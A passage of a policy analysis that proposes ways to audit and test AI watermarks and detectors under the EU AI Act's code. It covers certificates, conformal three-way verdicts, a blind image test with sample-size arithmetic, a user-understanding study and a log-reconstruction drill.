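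A provider could also disclose, on its own, which version of the watermark it runs, at what strength, and whether the watermark switches off where the model has little choice of words. If it does, the provider would state what share of each type of output goes unmarked. Without this disclosure, a company could truthfully announce that all its models watermark text while most of their short factual answers carry no signal. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing these settings wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because the attacks that succeed don't depend on them.

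#### What needs an auditor or a common venue

The proposed audits would cover how many keys a provider has, who holds them, how often they change and whether customers share them. An auditor could order texts through 20 customer accounts, then check on the provider's premises that one key detects them all. This test wouldn't rule out a second, hidden signal, so the auditor would also have to inspect the software the provider actually runs.

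The detector needs outside scrutiny too. A student it wrongly flags can now challenge the result only through the company that runs the detector. Under the proposal, providers would disclose how they calibrated their detectors and what the error rates are at the scale of real use, and people could dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.

The remaining proposals are a shared test protocol and a common interface for querying detectors. The protocol would fix text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates, and require separate results for each language and type of content. Evaluations in 11 languages found that text quality and detectability both vary, so a good average could hide a detector that barely works in one of them. The common interface would return a score with stated error rates. The Code's deadline of February 2027 covers connecting the detectors, but it doesn't make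 their error rates comparable.

### A certificate and a three-way verdict

Delbianco and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that even a detector offered in good faith will give uncertain results for many texts. Its provider should therefore state in advance when the detector can give an answer and how often its answers will be wrong.

Before release, the provider would issue a certificate identifying the model and detector versions, languages, text lengths and kinds of editing that it tested. The certificate would give the error rates for each combination and list the cases where the detector failed or wasn't tested. The paper stresses that this wouldn't be an EU certificate of conformity.

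The detector would then give one of three verdicts: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". It would reach them by conformal prediction, which compares a disputed text with texts whose origin is known. Suppose the provider has scored 999 marked and 999 unmarked news articles, all of similar length and with similar amounts of editing, and a disputed article comes in.

1. Four of the unmarked articles score at least as high as the disputed one. Counting the disputed article too, that is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. This is below the provider's limit of 1%, so the detector rules out "unmarked".
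2. Of the marked articles, 300 score at least as low. That makes 301 in 1,000, or 30.1%. This is well above the limit of 10%, so "marked" remains possible.
3. Only "marked" is left, so the verdict is "watermark supported".

If only "unmarked" were left, the verdict would be "not supported". If both or neither were left, it would be "inconclusive".

Wrongly attributing somebody's essay to a machine is usually worse than missing a mark, so the paper allows a 1% rate of the first mistake and 10% of the second. Stricter limits require larger samples. With fewer than 99 unmarked articles, the detector could never rule out "unmarked" at 1%, however high the score.

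In the simulation, replacing words in marked texts mostly made the method's verdicts inconclusive rather than wrong. As the share of replaced words in 1,600-token texts rose from zero to 40%, the share of marked texts with a "supported" verdict fell from 88% to 3%. Nearly all the others became inconclusive, and wrong "not supported" verdicts stayed within the 10% limit.

This works only if the known texts resemble the disputed one, and matching them on length and editing isn't enough. In two groups of texts with the same length and amount of editing, the detector was inconclusive 5% of the time in one and 52% in the other, because the model had less choice of words in the second. A certificate that left out how predictable the text was would mislead its readers.

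Each verdict would come as a signed report that identifies the exact text and the software versions, and never presents a score as the probability that AI wrote the text. After release, the provider would monitor the scores and recalibrate whenever the model or detector changed.

The certificate would give an authority specific claims to check, which the Code's high-level process description doesn't. But the provider would still write it, so unless an independent assessor reruns the tests, it is a better-organised self-declaration. Delbianco and colleagues also point out an awkward incentive, because a provider that makes its text detector more reliable loses a reason to keep it closed to the public.

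### A blind test of an image generator

An authority doesn't have to wait for certificates or auditors to test images. It could test the image generator as follows:

1. **Buy.** Officials open ordinary accounts under cover identities, on the website and in the phone app.
2. **Generate.** They make 200 pictures from new, unpublished prompts, in roughly the mix that real users request.
3. **Save.** They use every route that the product offers, including download and "copy image".
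4. **Share.** They post each picture on one of five platforms, which they choose at random, and download it from another account.
5. **Mix.** They add 2,995 unmarked pictures that went through the same platforms. These include photographs and pictures from generators that don't share the provider's watermark. They remove the file names and shuffle everything.
6. **Check.** Colleagues who don't know which pictures are marked submit them all to the public detector and record each answer and how long it took.
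7. **Count.** The officials compare the answers with the sealed list, then show the provider its mistakes and let it respond.

The colleagues must not know the right answers, because someone who knows that a picture is marked may try again until the detector finds the mark. They should also avoid the unlimited free access that signatories give authorities, since the provider would then know who was asking. Spreading about 3,200 checks over several accounts and weeks is slower but more realistic.

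#### How many pictures are enough

If a detector finds marked pictures at a true rate *p*, it finds all of *n* marked pictures with probability *pⁿ*. At a rate of 90%, the chance of a perfect score on 29 pictures is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a perfect score supports a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The same reasoning applies to false flags. If the detector wrongly flags unmarked pictures at a true rate *q*, it flags none of *n* unmarked pictures with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

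| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Result needed if there are no mistakes |
|---|---|
| Detection rate of at least 90% | 29 detections in 29 marked pictures |
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | No flags in 299 unmarked pictures |
| False-positive rate of at most 0.1% | No flags in 2,995 unmarked pictures |
| False-positive rate of at most 0.01% | No flags in 29,956 unmarked pictures |

The last row shows that the pass mark from Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva is demanding, because an authority would need nearly 30,000 unmarked pictures to confirm it.

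A test with 29 marked pictures can show with 95% confidence that a detector's true rate is at least 90%, but only if the detector misses none of them. A detector with a true rate of 95% would miss at least one, and so fail, about 77% of the time. With 200 pictures, the authority can allow up to 12 misses at the same confidence, and the same detector would pass about 80% of the time.

Failing the small test wouldn't prove a breach either, which matters if the result is to support a fine. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is *below* 90%, the authority would need at least seven misses in 29. One to six misses would be inconclusive, and the authority would need to test more pictures.

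The numbers hold only under certain assumptions:

- The pictures are random draws from the outputs that the claim covers. Twenty-nine portraits support nothing about logos.
- The results are independent. If all 29 pictures come from one prompt and one platform, they are closer to a single observation.
- The provider doesn't change the watermark or the detector during the test.
- The authority fixes the number of pictures in advance and doesn't stop when it likes the result.
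- An "inconclusive" answer counts as a miss for a marked picture, and the authority reports separately how often it occurs for unmarked ones.

When an authority runs many tests, some providers may also score well by luck. If it tested 20 providers whose detectors all had a true rate of exactly 90%, about one would get a perfect score on 29 pictures.

The procedure needs changes for text. Most text detectors aren't open to the public, so the provider will usually know that an authority is asking. The authority can still hide the right answers by mixing marked and unmarked texts, and an approved researcher could submit the same texts to see whether the authority gets special treatment. A 90% pass mark would be unrealistic for short passages, so the authority would do better to check the error rates that the provider has certified.

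### Testing whether people understand the answer

A detector that passes the blind test can still leave people misinformed, so it also needs the user study that the Code makes optional.

A simple study could recruit 600 adults with no background in AI, including older people and people who use screen readers. Half would judge a set of pictures with the provider's detector and half without it. The set would contain marked AI pictures, AI pictures that have lost their mark, and photographs. For each picture, participants would say that AI made it, that AI did not make it, or that there was no way to tell.

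The crucial case is an AI picture with no surviving mark, where the detector's result can't show whether the picture is AI-made. If people with the detector call such pictures genuine more often than people without it, the detector is making them worse at recognizing these pictures as AI-made, even if it helps with marked ones.

The study should also set a minimum level of understanding, such as 80% of people interpreting each message correctly. If 85% of the 300 people with the detector did so, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the result would just exceed that minimum. The study can't show whether people would open a detector at home, because the researchers have put one in front of them.

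### Reconstructing an incident from the logs

A better test for logs is to give someone a log and a problem to solve with it, because an auditor can check off the fields without learning whether anyone could use them.

The logistics firm in Porto could serve as an example. With the management's consent, officials open a dummy vacancy and send 40 invented applications through the CV-screening tool. They plant several faults and seal a list of them. One CV has two columns, one file is damaged so that the tool crashes, and halfway through somebody changes the cut-off score. Six weeks later, a second team gets only the logs and has two days to answer these questions:

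- Which version and settings produced each score?
- What did the file reader extract from the two-column CV?
- Which application has no result, and why?
- When did the cut-off change, and who changed it?
- Did a recruiter review each rejection before the email went out?

The team can't contact the engineers, because in a real investigation they may have left the company or have a motive to withhold what they know. If the log held only times, versions and scores, the team could answer almost none of the questions. The fuller log from the earlier example would reveal the three extracted jobs and the change of cut-off, but the team would miss the crashed application if the software wrote no entry for it. The provider would then know to log crashed applications too.

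The drill tests whether a log is usable and, because the officials know what happened, partly whether it is accurate. A log can pass on five planted faults and still be useless for a sixth that nobody thought of, so the faults should change each time. Article 12 doesn't apply until December 2027, which leaves providers a year to hold such drills while failure still has few consequences. The provider of the image generator could voluntarily do the same by switching off its watermark on a test server for an hour and asking a colleague to find out when it was off.

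### Costs, keys and privacy

The blind test is the best arrangement for small firms because the authority pays for the staff, leaving the provider with almost no costs. Posting 200 pictures at three minutes each takes ten hours, and the authority can reuse the large set of unmarked pictures for many providers. The authority still needs enough staff to do the work, however, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of how slowly the EU is enforcing the AI Act and how few resources it has to do so.

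Audits and certificates would be much harder on small firms. The Code includes a commitment to simplify compliance for them, and its measures on documentation and training refer to a firm's size, but Measure 4.2 on testing doesn't. One solution is to certify the component, so that a model maker or watermark supplier pays for the full assessment and the greeting-card app's developer only checks that the app's processing doesn't damage the mark. The Code already lets firms that supply models or marking tools sign up for this purpose.

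The need to keep keys secret justifies restricting some tests, but not refusing all of them. Neither the blind test nor the user study needs a key. An audit of key management does, but an auditor can inspect how a provider stores and uses its keys without copying them, as auditors already do in other security-critical fields.

Most of the tests raise few privacy problems because the authority can make its own pictures, license photographs and write the job applications itself. Monitoring after release is harder. To measure its error rate on real texts, a provider would like to keep what people submit, but the Code calls for deleting that content immediately. Keeping only the score, length and language of each text would be enough to notice that something had changed. The Code allows some data processing to make sure that the detector works, if the provider has a valid legal basis.

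### When the benchmark becomes the letter

A fixed benchmark would give providers certainty, but it would also let them design for the test. If the official test used 30 named alterations, a provider could, without cheating, train its watermark to survive those 30 and neglect the rest. McBarnet's warning about precise thresholds applies here too.

Keeping everything secret would be worse, because it would be unfair to fine a provider for failing a standard it couldn't know. The EU's response to the Volkswagen scandal suggests a way to avoid both problems. Since 2017, new car models have had to pass a test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. The published rules set the permitted ranges of temperature and altitude and the mix of town, country and motorway driving, but the route and the traffic vary. At first, the rules also allowed diesel cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory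 limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments are less exact. This allowance was generous, but manufacturers knew what limit they had to meet.

An authority could similarly publish the pass mark, the types of picture, the list of platforms and the statistical method, but keep the prompts and photographs secret and replace them every round. A few alterations in each round could come from outside the published list. A provider shouldn't be fined the first time it fails on those, but it would have to fix the problems found.

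The pass mark also has to rise as the technology improves. The authority could run two or three commercially available marking products through the same test each year and base the pass mark on their results. Nobody would then need to rewrite the rule when better products appeared.

Even then, a pass should count only as evidence of compliance, not as proof. Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests for years by using illegal software.
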